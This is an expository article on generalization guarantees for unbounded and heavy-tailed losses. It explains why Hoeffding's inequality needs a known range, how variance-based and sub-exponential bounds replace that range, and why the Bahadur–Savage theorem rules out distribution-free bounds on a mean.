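# Generalization guarantees for unbounded and heavy-tailed losses

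## What does a PAC guarantee say, and where does the loss enter?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule fitted to a finite set of examples will also work on new ones. Its central results are generalization guarantees, theorems that limit how far a rule's average performance on those examples can be from its expected performance on new ones. The best-known kind is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984 for yes-or-no classification. In 1992, David Haussler formalized a version that doesn't assume a perfect rule exists. The general form, which allows many kinds of error, goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

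Most of these theorems assume that the loss has a maximum value and that the learner knows this value in advance. The assumption holds automatically in classification. In many other problems it is false, or true only with a maximum so large that the theorem becomes useless.

### Sample, predictor, loss, risk

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the setting with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas taste good. The newcomer tries some papayas, notes the colour, softness and taste of each, and forms a rule for choosing papayas at the market.

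Each such record is an example $z$. Examples come from a probability distribution $D$ that the learner does not know, and the sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from it. The rule is a predictor $h$. The loss $L(h, z)$ is a non-negative number that measures how badly $h$ does on $z$. Averaging the loss over the distribution gives the risk, and averaging it over the sample gives the empirical risk:

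$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[L(h, z)], \qquad \hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n L(h, z_i).$$

The learner wants a small risk but can compute only the empirical risk. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) therefore chooses the predictor with the smallest empirical risk, but without some restriction it can fail badly. For example, a predictor could memorize the taste of every papaya in the sample and answer "not tasty" for all others. Its empirical risk is zero, but if half the island's papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, it is wrong half the time on new ones.

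The learner fixes a class $H$ of predictors before seeing the data, for instance all rules that answer "tasty" inside some rectangle of colours and softnesses, and then runs ERM over $H$ to get a predictor $\hat h$. The excess risk of $\hat h$ is $R(\hat h) - R(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the predictor in $H$ with the smallest risk (assuming there is one). It measures the extra risk that comes from having a sample instead of the distribution, but not how good the class is.

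### The guarantee

A learner has a PAC guarantee for the class $H$ if, for every error $\varepsilon > 0$ and every failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size $n(\varepsilon, \delta)$ such that, for every distribution $D$ and every $n \ge n(\varepsilon, \delta)$,

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\left[\, R(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in H} R(h) + \varepsilon \,\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With enough examples, the learner has probability at least $1-\delta$ of choosing a predictor whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class, whatever the distribution.

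The sample is the only source of randomness in this statement, since the distribution and the class are fixed. The predictor $\hat h$ and its risk are random because they depend on the sample. So $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a sample that misleads the learner, not the chance that the next prediction is wrong. Suppose 70% of the island's papayas are tasty and the newcomer tries ten. With probability $0.3^{10}$, about six in a million, none of the ten is tasty, and ERM may return the rule "no papaya is tasty", which has 70% error. No algorithm can rule out such a sample, so $\delta$ cannot be zero. The guarantee allows an error $\varepsilon$ because even a representative sample misses fine details of the distribution.

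The same two parameters appear in the simpler problem of estimating a single mean. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, ask for the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that an estimate $\hat\mu$ of a mean $\mu$ satisfies $\Pr[|\hat\mu - \mu| > \varepsilon] \le \delta$, and note the resemblance to PAC learning. The two problems are closely related because the risk of a fixed predictor is a mean, and the empirical risk is the sample average that estimates it.

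### From one predictor to the whole class

Most proofs of PAC guarantees begin with a single predictor $h$, chosen before anyone draws the sample. Its losses $L(h, z_1), \dots, L(h, z_n)$ are then independent, each with mean $R(h)$. By the law of large numbers their average tends to $R(h)$, but this gives no information about any particular $n$. For that the proof needs a concentration inequality, usually Hoeffding's, which requires a known interval containing the loss. When the interval is $[0, 1]$,

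$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat R(h) - R(h)| > \varepsilon\,\right] \le 2 e^{-2 n \varepsilon^2}.$$

This inequality does not apply to $\hat h$, because the learner picked $\hat h$ by looking at the sample. Among many predictors, some will do well on the sample by luck, and ERM tends to find them. The remedy is a uniform bound, one that holds for all predictors in the class at the same time. If the class is finite, the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the $|H|$ predictors has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and this is at most $\delta$ once

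$$n \ge \frac{\log(2|H|/\delta)}{2 \varepsilon^2}$$

The logarithm here is natural. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 2,442 examples for a thousand predictors and 3,823 for a million. The number of examples grows only logarithmically with the size of the class, so the union bound is less wasteful than it looks.

For an infinite class the sum is infinite, so the proof needs another measure of how rich the class is. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Another is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses in the class can correlate with random plus and minus signs. *Understanding Machine Learning* also gives a crude substitute, which is to count the predictors that a computer can represent. There are at most $2^{64d}$ predictors with $d$ 64-bit parameters, so $\log|H|$ is at most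 about $44d$.

What remains is to get from the uniform bound to the excess risk. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap $|R(h) - \hat R(h)|$ over the class. Then

$$R(\hat h) \;\le\; \hat R(\hat h) + \Delta \;\le\; \hat R(h^*) + \Delta \;\le\; R(h^*) + 2\Delta.$$

The outer inequalities hold by the definition of $\Delta$, and the middle one holds because $\hat h$ has the smallest empirical risk in the class. So the excess risk of ERM is at most twice the largest gap. In the example with a thousand predictors, the excess risk is below 0.05 if every gap is below 0.025, which takes 9,765 examples.

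The factor-two argument works for any loss with a finite risk, and the union bound doesn't depend on the size of the loss either. For a finite class, the size of the loss matters only in the concentration inequality for a single predictor. If the loss lies in $[a, b]$, the required sample size grows by a factor of $(b-a)^2$, and if no such interval exists, the formula gives no sample size.

Guarantees for infinite classes usually depend on the loss's range as well, since the standard complexity arguments use the same type of concentration inequality. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, observe that most generalization bounds hold only for bounded losses, an assumption typically made for convenience because it lets the standard tools apply. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical Risk Minimization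 for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, start from the same factor-two inequality and add that essentially all ERM theory assumes bounded losses or losses with very thin tails.

### Losses with no natural bound

This assumption is easy to miss in classification. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so it lies in $[0, 1]$ by definition, and the risk is the probability of a mistake. No distribution over examples can push the loss outside this interval, so a guarantee can cover every distribution without a separate assumption that the loss is bounded. *Understanding Machine Learning* defines PAC learnability for any non-negative loss, but its theorem on finite classes adds the condition that the loss lies in $[0, 1]$.

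In regression, by contrast, the loss can be unbounded. Suppose the outcome is $y = f(x) + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the loss is the squared error $(y - h(x))^2$. Even the perfect predictor $h = f$ has loss $\xi^2$, which has no upper limit. Its risk is 1, but about one example in 370 has a loss above 9. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, treat squared error and log loss as the main unbounded cases. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists these two along with absolute error and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

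Log loss, which is used to train language models, equals $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. It grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that, unlike classification error, log loss is unbounded and has no well-understood tail behaviour. One solution is to change the predictor so that its loss is bounded. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) does this by mixing the model's output with a uniform distribution over all $V$ tokens (words or pieces of words), with weight $\alpha$ on the uniform part. Every token then has probability at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss is at most $\log(V/\alpha)$. With $V = 50{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this maximum is about 13, while the average loss is around 2.

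Importance-weighted losses arise when the sample comes from one distribution but the goal is low expected loss under a different target distribution. The loss on each example is multiplied by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. This ratio can be very large for examples that the sampling distribution rarely produces.

Finally, the loss may be actual damage, in money, buildings or lives. This loss is bounded in principle. Chen and Wang (2024) remark in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that most people agree the total amount of money in the world is finite. But the required sample size grows with the square of the loss's range, and a range as wide as the world's wealth makes it too large to be useful.

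### Moments and tails

Without a bounded range, a guarantee needs some other limit on how often large losses occur, usually a moment. The moment of order $p$ is $M_p = \mathbb{E}[L^p]$, so $M_1$ is the risk. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the second moment about the mean, $\mathbb{E}[(L - M_1)^2]$, and for a loss with a finite mean it is finite exactly when $M_2$ is. If $M_p$ is finite, all lower moments are finite. A finite $M_p$ also limits the tail, the probability that the loss exceeds a high level $t$, because Markov's inequality gives $\Pr[L > t] \le M_p / t^p$.

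A sub-Gaussian variable has tails that fall at least as fast as a normal distribution's, roughly like $e^{-ct^2}$ for some constant $c$. A heavy-tailed loss has a tail that falls slowly, typically like a power $t^{-\alpha}$, and then only the moments of order below $\alpha$ are finite. The squared normal noise above is unbounded but not heavy-tailed. Its tail, roughly $e^{-t/2}$, is somewhat thicker than a sub-Gaussian tail, but all its moments are finite.

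The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Take $\Pr[L > t] = t^{-\alpha}$ for $t \ge 1$, with $\alpha = 1.5$. (Some works quote the exponent of the density, which is one higher. In the convention of *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* this distribution has exponent 2.5.) Such a loss can come from quite ordinary regression. If the noise satisfies $\Pr[|\xi| > s] = s^{-3}$ for $s \ge 1$, its own variance is finite, but squaring halves the exponent, and $\xi^2$ has exactly this Pareto distribution. The moments of a non-negative variable follow from integrating its tail:

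$$M_1 = \int_0^\infty \Pr[L > t]\, dt = 1 + \int_1^\infty t^{-3/2}\, dt = 3,$$

$$M_2 = \int_0^\infty 2t \Pr[L > t]\, dt = 1 + 2\int_1^\infty t^{-1/2}\, dt = \infty.$$

So the risk is 3 and the variance is infinite. Replacing $L$ by the smaller of $L$ and some cap $B$ shows where the difference comes from:

| Cap $B$ | Probability that $L > B$ | Mean with cap | Second moment with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
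| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 2.98 | 397 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 2.998 | 3,997 |

A cap of 10,000 lowers the mean by less than one per cent, but the second moment keeps growing as the cap rises. Moments between the first and the second can still be finite. Here $M_p = 1.5/(1.5 - p)$ for $p < 1.5$, so $M_{1.2} = 5$. Some guarantees need only a bound on such a moment. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026), for example, bounds the risk uniformly over a class, given a bound on $M_p$ for some $p$ above 1 and at most 2.

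Every finite sample has a finite variance, so no one can observe an infinite variance directly. Chen and Wang explain that, in practice, infinite moments mean the sample moments need not converge as the sample grows. They report that financial returns typically have a finite mean but an infinite fourth or fifth moment. If the fourth moment is infinite, the squared error of even a constant forecast of returns has infinite variance.

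Recorded damage can be even more extreme. The tail exponents that Chen and Wang collect run from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber incidents. These estimates rest on the few largest events in each record and should be treated with some caution. When the exponent $\alpha$ is 1 or below, even the mean is infinite, so a guarantee about expected loss has no finite quantity to bound. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, handles this by imposing a maximum damage. Its estimate of the mean then grows in proportion to that maximum raised to the power $1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.65$, raising the maximum tenfold more than doubles the estimated mean, even though the data are unchanged.

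## Why does Hoeffding's inequality need a known range?

Hoeffding's inequality, published in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994), applies only to sums of bounded random variables. Its proof has three steps. Two work for any loss with a finite mean, and the third uses the range.

### The proof

Fix a predictor $h$, write $L_i$ for its loss on the $i$-th example and $R$ for its risk, and suppose that the loss lies in $[a, b]$. Take any $\lambda > 0$. The average loss exceeds $R$ by $\varepsilon$ or more exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum_i (L_i - R)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality, applied to this exponential, gives

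$$\Pr[\hat R - R \ge \varepsilon] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \sum_i (L_i - R)}\right].$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent variables the mean of a product is the product of the means. The second step is therefore

$$\Pr[\hat R - R \ge \varepsilon] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon} \left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda (L - R)}\right]\right)^n.$$

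Everything now depends on the exponential moment $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(L-R)}]$. The third step, Hoeffding's lemma, bounds it by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda (L - R)}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2 (b-a)^2 / 8}.$$

The proof of the lemma in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) starts from the convexity of the exponential. Between $a$ and $b$, the curve $e^{\lambda x}$ lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints. Taking expectations along that line shows that, among all losses in $[a,b]$ with mean $R$, the largest exponential moment belongs to the one that takes only the values $a$ and $b$. Let $p = (R-a)/(b-a)$ be its probability of being $b$, and let $u = \lambda(b-a)$. The logarithm of its exponential moment about the mean is

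$$H(u) = -pu + \log(1 - p + p e^u).$$

Both $H$ and its first derivative are zero at $u = 0$. The second derivative has the form $r(1-r)$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1, so it is at most $1/4$. Taylor's theorem then gives $H(u) \le u^2/8$, which proves the lemma. The proof needs a finite $b$ because it bounds the exponential by a line drawn between the endpoints of the range.

Putting the lemma into the second step leaves the exponent $-\lambda n \varepsilon + n\lambda^2(b-a)^2/8$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon/(b-a)^2$. The same argument applied to $-L$ handles averages that are too low, and adding the two probabilities gives

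$$\Pr[\,|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\,] \le 2 \exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

The Pareto loss with tail $t^{-1.5}$ has an infinite exponential moment for every $\lambda > 0$, because $e^{\lambda t}$ outgrows every power of $t$. The first two steps remain valid, but they only bound a probability by infinity. *Sharp Concentration Results for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Bakhshizadeh, Maleki and de la Pena, 2020) avoids this by setting losses above some level to zero before taking exponentials, then adding the probability that any of the $n$ losses exceeds that level. For a power tail, this extra probability falls only like a power, so the bound no longer decays exponentially. When losses are non-negative, the exponential moment can be infinite on only one side, because $e^{-\lambda L}$ never exceeds 1, so one-sided inequalities are still possible.

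### What a wide range costs

Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to at most $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{(b-a)^2 \log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 examples when the loss has range 1 and a million times as many, about 18.4 billion, when the range is 1,000.

Some losses do need roughly as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality requires. A loss that is 0 or 1,000 with equal probability has a standard deviation of 500, and the normal approximation gives a required sample size of about 9.6 billion. Hoeffding's inequality is within a factor of two of that. Most losses with range 1,000 are much less spread out, but the formula gives the same sample size for them because it depends on the loss only through its range.

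The sample size depends on the ratio $\varepsilon/(b-a)$, so rescaling the loss does not change it. Dividing the loss by 1,000 reduces the range to 1, but it also reduces an error of 0.01 to 0.00001, and the formula again gives 18.4 billion. With only 18,445 examples, the guarantee on the new scale is 0.01, which is an error of 10 in the original units.

The range also has to be known, because a learner who knows only that some maximum exists can't compute the bound, even though the inequality holds. The largest loss in the sample is a poor substitute for the true maximum, since a loss that occurs once in a million draws will be missing from 99% of samples of size 10,000. Without some assumption about the tail, no procedure can give a finite upper bound on the mean that is reliable for every distribution.

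For a finite class, the union bound again replaces $\log(2/\delta)$ with $\log(2|H|/\delta)$. With range 1, going from one predictor to a million raises the required sample size from 18,445 to 87,522, less than a fivefold increase, while a range a thousand times wider needs a million times the data. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) notes that making a bound hold for many events at once typically introduces a logarithmic term. Here the logarithm comes from the exponential moment, so a proof that cannot use exponential moments may need a sample size that grows faster with $|H|$.

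### Infinite classes

For an infinite class, the usual proof treats the largest gap as a single random quantity:

$$G = \sup_{h \in H} \left( R(h) - \hat R(h) \right).$$

The proof then bounds two things separately, the distance of $G$ from its own expectation and the size of that expectation.

McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 handles the distance. It applies to any function $f$ of independent inputs for which replacing the $k$-th input changes the value by at most a constant $c_k$, whatever the other inputs are. Under this bounded-differences condition,

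$$\Pr[f - \mathbb{E}f \ge t] \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_k c_k^2}\right).$$

If losses lie in $[a,b]$, replacing one example changes every empirical risk, and therefore $G$, by at most $(b-a)/n$. McDiarmid's inequality then gives the bound $\exp(-2nt^2/(b-a)^2)$, with the same exponent that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one predictor. The exponents match because the proof of McDiarmid's inequality writes $f - \mathbb{E}f$ as the sum of the changes in the expected value of $f$ as the examples are revealed one at a time, and applies Hoeffding's lemma to each change. If the loss is unbounded, a single example can change an empirical risk by any amount, so no constant $c_k$ bounds the change. *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (2013) lists this among the chief limitations of McDiarmid's inequality.

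The expectation of $G$ is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Maurer and Pontil (2021) note in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities* that bounding this complexity doesn't necessarily require bounded losses, and that Lipschitz properties matter more. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. When the loss is a Lipschitz function of the residual $h(x) - y$ with constant $K$, a contraction argument bounds the complexity of the losses by $K$ times that of the predictors, which is usually easier to calculate.

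Absolute error has $K = 1$ everywhere. Squared error does not have a finite $K$ on the whole line, since

$$|u^2 - v^2| = |u+v|\,|u-v|.$$

If all residuals lie in $[-M, M]$, squared error has Lipschitz constant $2M$. Without a bound on the residuals, it has no finite Lipschitz constant, so squared error requires boundedness at a step that would not otherwise need it.

Sharper results replace McDiarmid's inequality with Talagrand's, which also uses the variance. As *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes with applications* (2007) states it, let $F$ be a countable class of functions with $|f| \le a$, let $Z = \sup_{f \in F} \sum_i f(z_i)$, and let $V$ be the expectation of $\sup_{f \in F} \sum_i f(z_i)^2$. Then, for some universal constant $K$,

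$$\Pr[Z \ge \mathbb{E}Z + t] \le K \exp\left(-\frac{t}{Ka} \log\left(1 + \frac{ta}{V}\right)\right).$$

For small $t$, the exponent is about $-t^2/(KV)$, which does not depend on $a$. But for any fixed $t$ and $V$, the exponent tends to zero as $a$ grows, so the inequality no longer gives a useful bound.

In *Learning without Concentration*, Mendelson (2014) attributes the popularity of the boundedness assumption to two tools, contraction and Talagrand's inequality, neither of which holds in general without it. The standard theorem for least squares assumes boundedness, so it excludes even a linear model with normal noise. Mendelson sees no realistic hope of extending its proof to unbounded problems without a totally new argument.

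The theorem can give a poor bound even when everything is bounded. In one of Mendelson's examples, the inputs are $d$ random signs, the predictors are linear with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most $R_0$, and the noise is $\pm\sigma$. For large $n$, the theorem bounds the squared estimation error by a constant times $R_0^2 d/n$. The correct rate is $\sigma^2 d/n$, which goes to zero with the noise. The theorem's bound depends instead on $R_0$, the largest value that the predictors can take, even when the data contain almost no noise.

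It is less clear how much of learning theory depends on Talagrand's inequality. Bartlett and Mendelson (2006), in their *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, argue that in the vast majority of results it only improves the dependence on the failure probability $\delta$, from a power of $1/\delta$ to a logarithm, and that the error rates would hold without it. They add that the results that do need it do not extend to unbounded classes.

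### Bringing in the variance

Bartlett and Mendelson describe Talagrand's inequality as Bernstein's inequality for a class of functions. For a single predictor, Bernstein's inequality and its close relative, Bennett's, come from the same proof as Hoeffding's with a different lemma. Suppose the loss has variance $\sigma^2$ and never differs from its mean by more than $B$, which is always true if $B$ is the range. Then

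$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(L-R)}\right] \le \exp\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{B^2}\left(e^{\lambda B} - 1 - \lambda B\right)\right),$$

and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives Bennett's inequality:

$$\Pr[\hat R - R \ge \varepsilon] \le \exp\left(-\frac{n\sigma^2}{B^2}\, g\!\left(\frac{B\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\right)\right), \qquad g(u) = (1+u)\log(1+u) - u.$$

Bernstein's inequality is slightly weaker and easier to use. It replaces the right-hand side by $\exp(-n\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2 + 2B\varepsilon/3))$. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, give the combined Bennett–Bernstein result as a bound on the error. In two-sided form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

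$$|\hat R - R| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{B \log(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The range now appears only in the second term, which shrinks like $1/n$ while the first shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

If the variance is 1 in the earlier example with range 1,000, the sample size needed for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ falls from 18.4 billion to about 262,000. At that size the variance term is 0.0053 and the range term is 0.0047, so the range still accounts for almost half of the error. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives about 9.7 million examples, while the variance term alone would require 7.4 million.

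The "lower-order" range term is therefore smaller than the variance term only when $n$ is large enough. The two terms are equal at $n = B^2\log(2/\delta)/(18\sigma^2)$, about 205,000 in this example, and below that size the range term is larger. In Hoeffding's inequality, the required sample size grows with the square of the range. Here, the sample size above which the variance term dominates grows that way instead.

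### Estimating the variance from the data

Bernstein's inequality requires a known variance, and a learner who knows the range often doesn't know the variance. An empirical Bernstein bound puts the sample variance $V_n$ in its place. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved such a bound for losses in $[0,1]$. For a range $B$ it becomes

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{2V_n \log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7B\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

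with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof first shows that the sample standard deviation is unlikely to fall far below the true one, then substitutes it into Bennett's inequality. Estimating the variance makes the constant in the range term about seven times larger. In the running example, with $V_n = 1$, the bound takes about 1.15 million examples to reach an error of 0.01.

The bound needs the range term. A loss that is 1,000 with probability one in a million, and zero otherwise, has a variance of almost exactly 1. About 77% of samples of size 262,000 contain no large loss, so their empirical risk and sample variance are both zero. On those samples, the bound without the range term would put the risk at zero, but the true risk is 0.001.

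Newer empirical Bernstein bounds lose less tightness when the variance is unknown. Wang and Ramdas call such a bound sharp if its leading term matches, constants included, that of the bound available when the variance is known. The 2009 bound narrowly misses this standard because its proof splits $\delta$ evenly between the mean and the variance. An uneven split is enough to make it sharp. The sharp bounds still assume that the learner knows an interval containing the data.

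Because the bound is tighter for predictors with small sample variance, Maurer and Pontil propose minimizing the empirical risk plus a multiple of $\sqrt{V_n/n}$. If some optimal predictor has zero variance, the excess risk of this method falls like $1/n$, and they give an example where the excess risk of ordinary empirical risk minimization falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

### Tail conditions that can replace a range

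Hoeffding's proof uses the range only to bound the exponential moment, so one can assume the bound directly. If, for some known $s$ and every $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(L-R)}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2},$$

then the loss is sub-Gaussian, and $n \ge 2s^2\log(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice. Hoeffding's lemma is the special case $s = (b-a)/2$. For $s = 1$ and the usual $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ this gives 73,778 examples, even if the loss has no maximum.

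Squared error with normal noise $\xi$ just misses this condition, because $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\xi^2}]$ is finite only for $\lambda < 1/2$. It is sub-exponential, meaning roughly that its tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$ for some constant $c$. The 2021 paper by Maurer and Pontil measures such tails by the sub-exponential norm

$$\|X\|_{\psi_1} = \sup_{p > 1} \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}|X|^p\right)^{1/p}}{p},$$

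which is finite when the $p$-th root of the $p$-th moment grows no faster than $p$. They prove a version of McDiarmid's inequality in which this norm of the change caused by each input takes the place of $c_k$. For a sample average, with $K = \|L - R\|_{\psi_1}$, it gives

$$\Pr[\hat R - R > \varepsilon] \le \exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{4e^2K^2 + 2eK\varepsilon}\right).$$

This bound has the same form as Bernstein's inequality, with $K$ in place of both the standard deviation and the range. For squared standard normal noise, $K$ is just below 1, and the formula gives about 1.1 million examples for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The normal approximation suggests that 77,000 would be enough, so the constants are loose. Hoeffding's inequality gives no sample size for this noise because its range is infinite.

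The extension to infinite classes is short. Maurer and Pontil obtain the usual Rademacher bound with the data's sub-exponential norm in place of the range, provided that this norm is finite and all the losses are Lipschitz with the same constant. This result covers linear regression with absolute error or the Huber loss. *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (2026) goes further by letting the effect of one input depend on another through a factor that need not be bounded.

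Talagrand's inequality has a similar extension. Bartlett and Mendelson suggested in 2006 that a sub-exponential norm might replace the bound on every function, and Adamczak proved such a result soon afterwards. The version quoted in *Hyper-sparse optimal aggregation* (2009) replaces the range with a norm of the largest value that any function in the class takes on the sample. Taking a maximum over $n$ examples can introduce a factor of order $\log n$. *Non-asymptotic estimates of the minimal risk in statistical learning* (2026) avoids that factor for exponential tails by truncating the functions and bounding the remainder separately. Adamczak's inequality is more general because it also allows tails like $e^{-t^\alpha}$ with $\alpha < 1$.

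*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls light-tailed variables of this kind "almost bounded" because they obey more or less the same exponential inequalities as bounded ones. The learner must also know $s$ or $K$ in advance, just as with a range. Variables with power tails are not sub-exponential, because a finite sub-exponential norm requires every moment to be finite. If each input's effect has only a bounded moment of order $p \ge 2$, the results tabulated in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* include a failure probability with a term that falls only like $t^{-p}$.

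## Can a mean be bounded from data with no assumption about its tail?

Every inequality so far requires a number that the learner knows before seeing the data, such as the range $B$ or the norm $K$. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no method can estimate everything it needs from the sample and still work for every distribution with a finite mean.

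### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a family $\mathcal F$ of distributions on the real line that meets three conditions:

1. every distribution in the family has a finite mean;
2. for every real number $m$, some distribution in the family has mean $m$;
3. the family contains all mixtures of its members, so if $P$ and $Q$ belong to it, $(1-q)P + qQ$ does too, for every $q$ between 0 and 1.

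A draw from such a mixture comes from $Q$ with probability $q$ and from $P$ otherwise. The conditions are mild. The family of all distributions with a finite mean meets them, and the 2022 blog post *You can't estimate the mean* gives two much smaller families that also meet them: all finite mixtures of normal distributions, and all distributions on finitely many points.

Let $\varphi$ be any function of the sample with values between 0 and 1. It could be the decision of a statistical test, or it could equal 1 when a confidence interval contains some particular number and 0 otherwise. Write $\mathcal F_m$ for the members of the family with mean $m$. Then the two quantities

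$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal F_m} \mathbb E_P[\varphi] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \inf_{P \in \mathcal F_m} \mathbb E_P[\varphi]$$

are the same for every $m$.

For the proof, take any $P$ in $\mathcal F_m$ and any other mean $m'$. For a small $q$, pick a distribution $H$ in the family with mean $m + (m'-m)/q$. The mixture $G = (1-q)P + qH$ then has mean $m'$. With probability $(1-q)^n$, a sample of size $n$ from $G$ contains no draw from $H$, and in that case it is simply a sample from $P$. Since $\varphi$ is never negative,

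$$\mathbb E_G[\varphi] \ge (1-q)^n\, \mathbb E_P[\varphi].$$

As $q$ goes to zero, $(1-q)^n$ goes to 1, so the supremum over $\mathcal F_{m'}$ is at least the supremum over $\mathcal F_m$. Swapping $m$ and $m'$ gives equality, and applying the argument to $1-\varphi$ gives the result for the infimum.

Suppose an interval contains the true mean with probability at least 95% for every distribution in the family, and let $\varphi$ equal 1 when the interval contains $m'$ and 0 otherwise. The expectation of $\varphi$ is at least 0.95 for every distribution with mean $m'$, so by the theorem it is at least 0.95 for every distribution in the family. Even if the true mean is 3, the interval must contain 1,000 with probability at least 95%, and the same holds for $10^{80}$ and every other number. The interval therefore has infinite length with probability at least 95%. Conversely, as Romano and Wolf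 (2000) state in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, if an interval is bounded with probability 1 under even one distribution, its coverage comes arbitrarily close to zero under others.

If a loss with a small mean is replaced by a loss of 1,000,000 with probability 1/100,000, the mean rises by about 10. The probability that 1,000 draws include no replaced loss is $0.99999^{1000}$, or about 0.99. An upper confidence bound that is valid 95% of the time for both distributions must exceed the original mean by about 10 in at least 95% of samples from the altered distribution. Since about 99% of those samples are unaffected, the bound must also be that high in at least 94% of samples from the original distribution. A million draws would reveal this change, but a loss of a billion with probability one in 100 million also raises the mean by about 10, and the probability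 that a million draws include no such loss is again about 0.99.

Without an assumption about the tail, a learner cannot bound the mean by randomizing or by deciding after each example whether to draw another. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, works through the theorem for both kinds of sampling. The paper also derives a corollary that a learner who wants only a point estimate of the mean cannot compute a reliable upper limit on the estimate's expected error from the data.

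### Why the t-test seems to be an exception

Student's t-test appears to contradict this. Its only assumption about the tail is a finite variance, and its error probability tends to the nominal level as $n$ grows. The one-sided version tests the hypothesis that a mean is zero or less, and at the 5% level it rejects that hypothesis when $\sqrt n$ times the sample average exceeds about 1.645 sample standard deviations.

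A variable that equals $p$ with probability $1-p$ and $-(1-p)$ with probability $p$ has mean zero. With probability $(1-p)^n$, all $n$ observations equal $p$, so the average is positive, the sample standard deviation is zero, and the test rejects a true hypothesis. For a million observations and $p = 10^{-8}$, this happens about 99% of the time. Setting $p = 0.01/n$ gives about the same failure rate at any sample size.

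The constant sample only simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose ordinary observations are normal with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, and a value of −10,000 occurs with probability 1/100,000. The overall mean is just below zero, yet with 1,000 observations the test rejects about 93% of the time.

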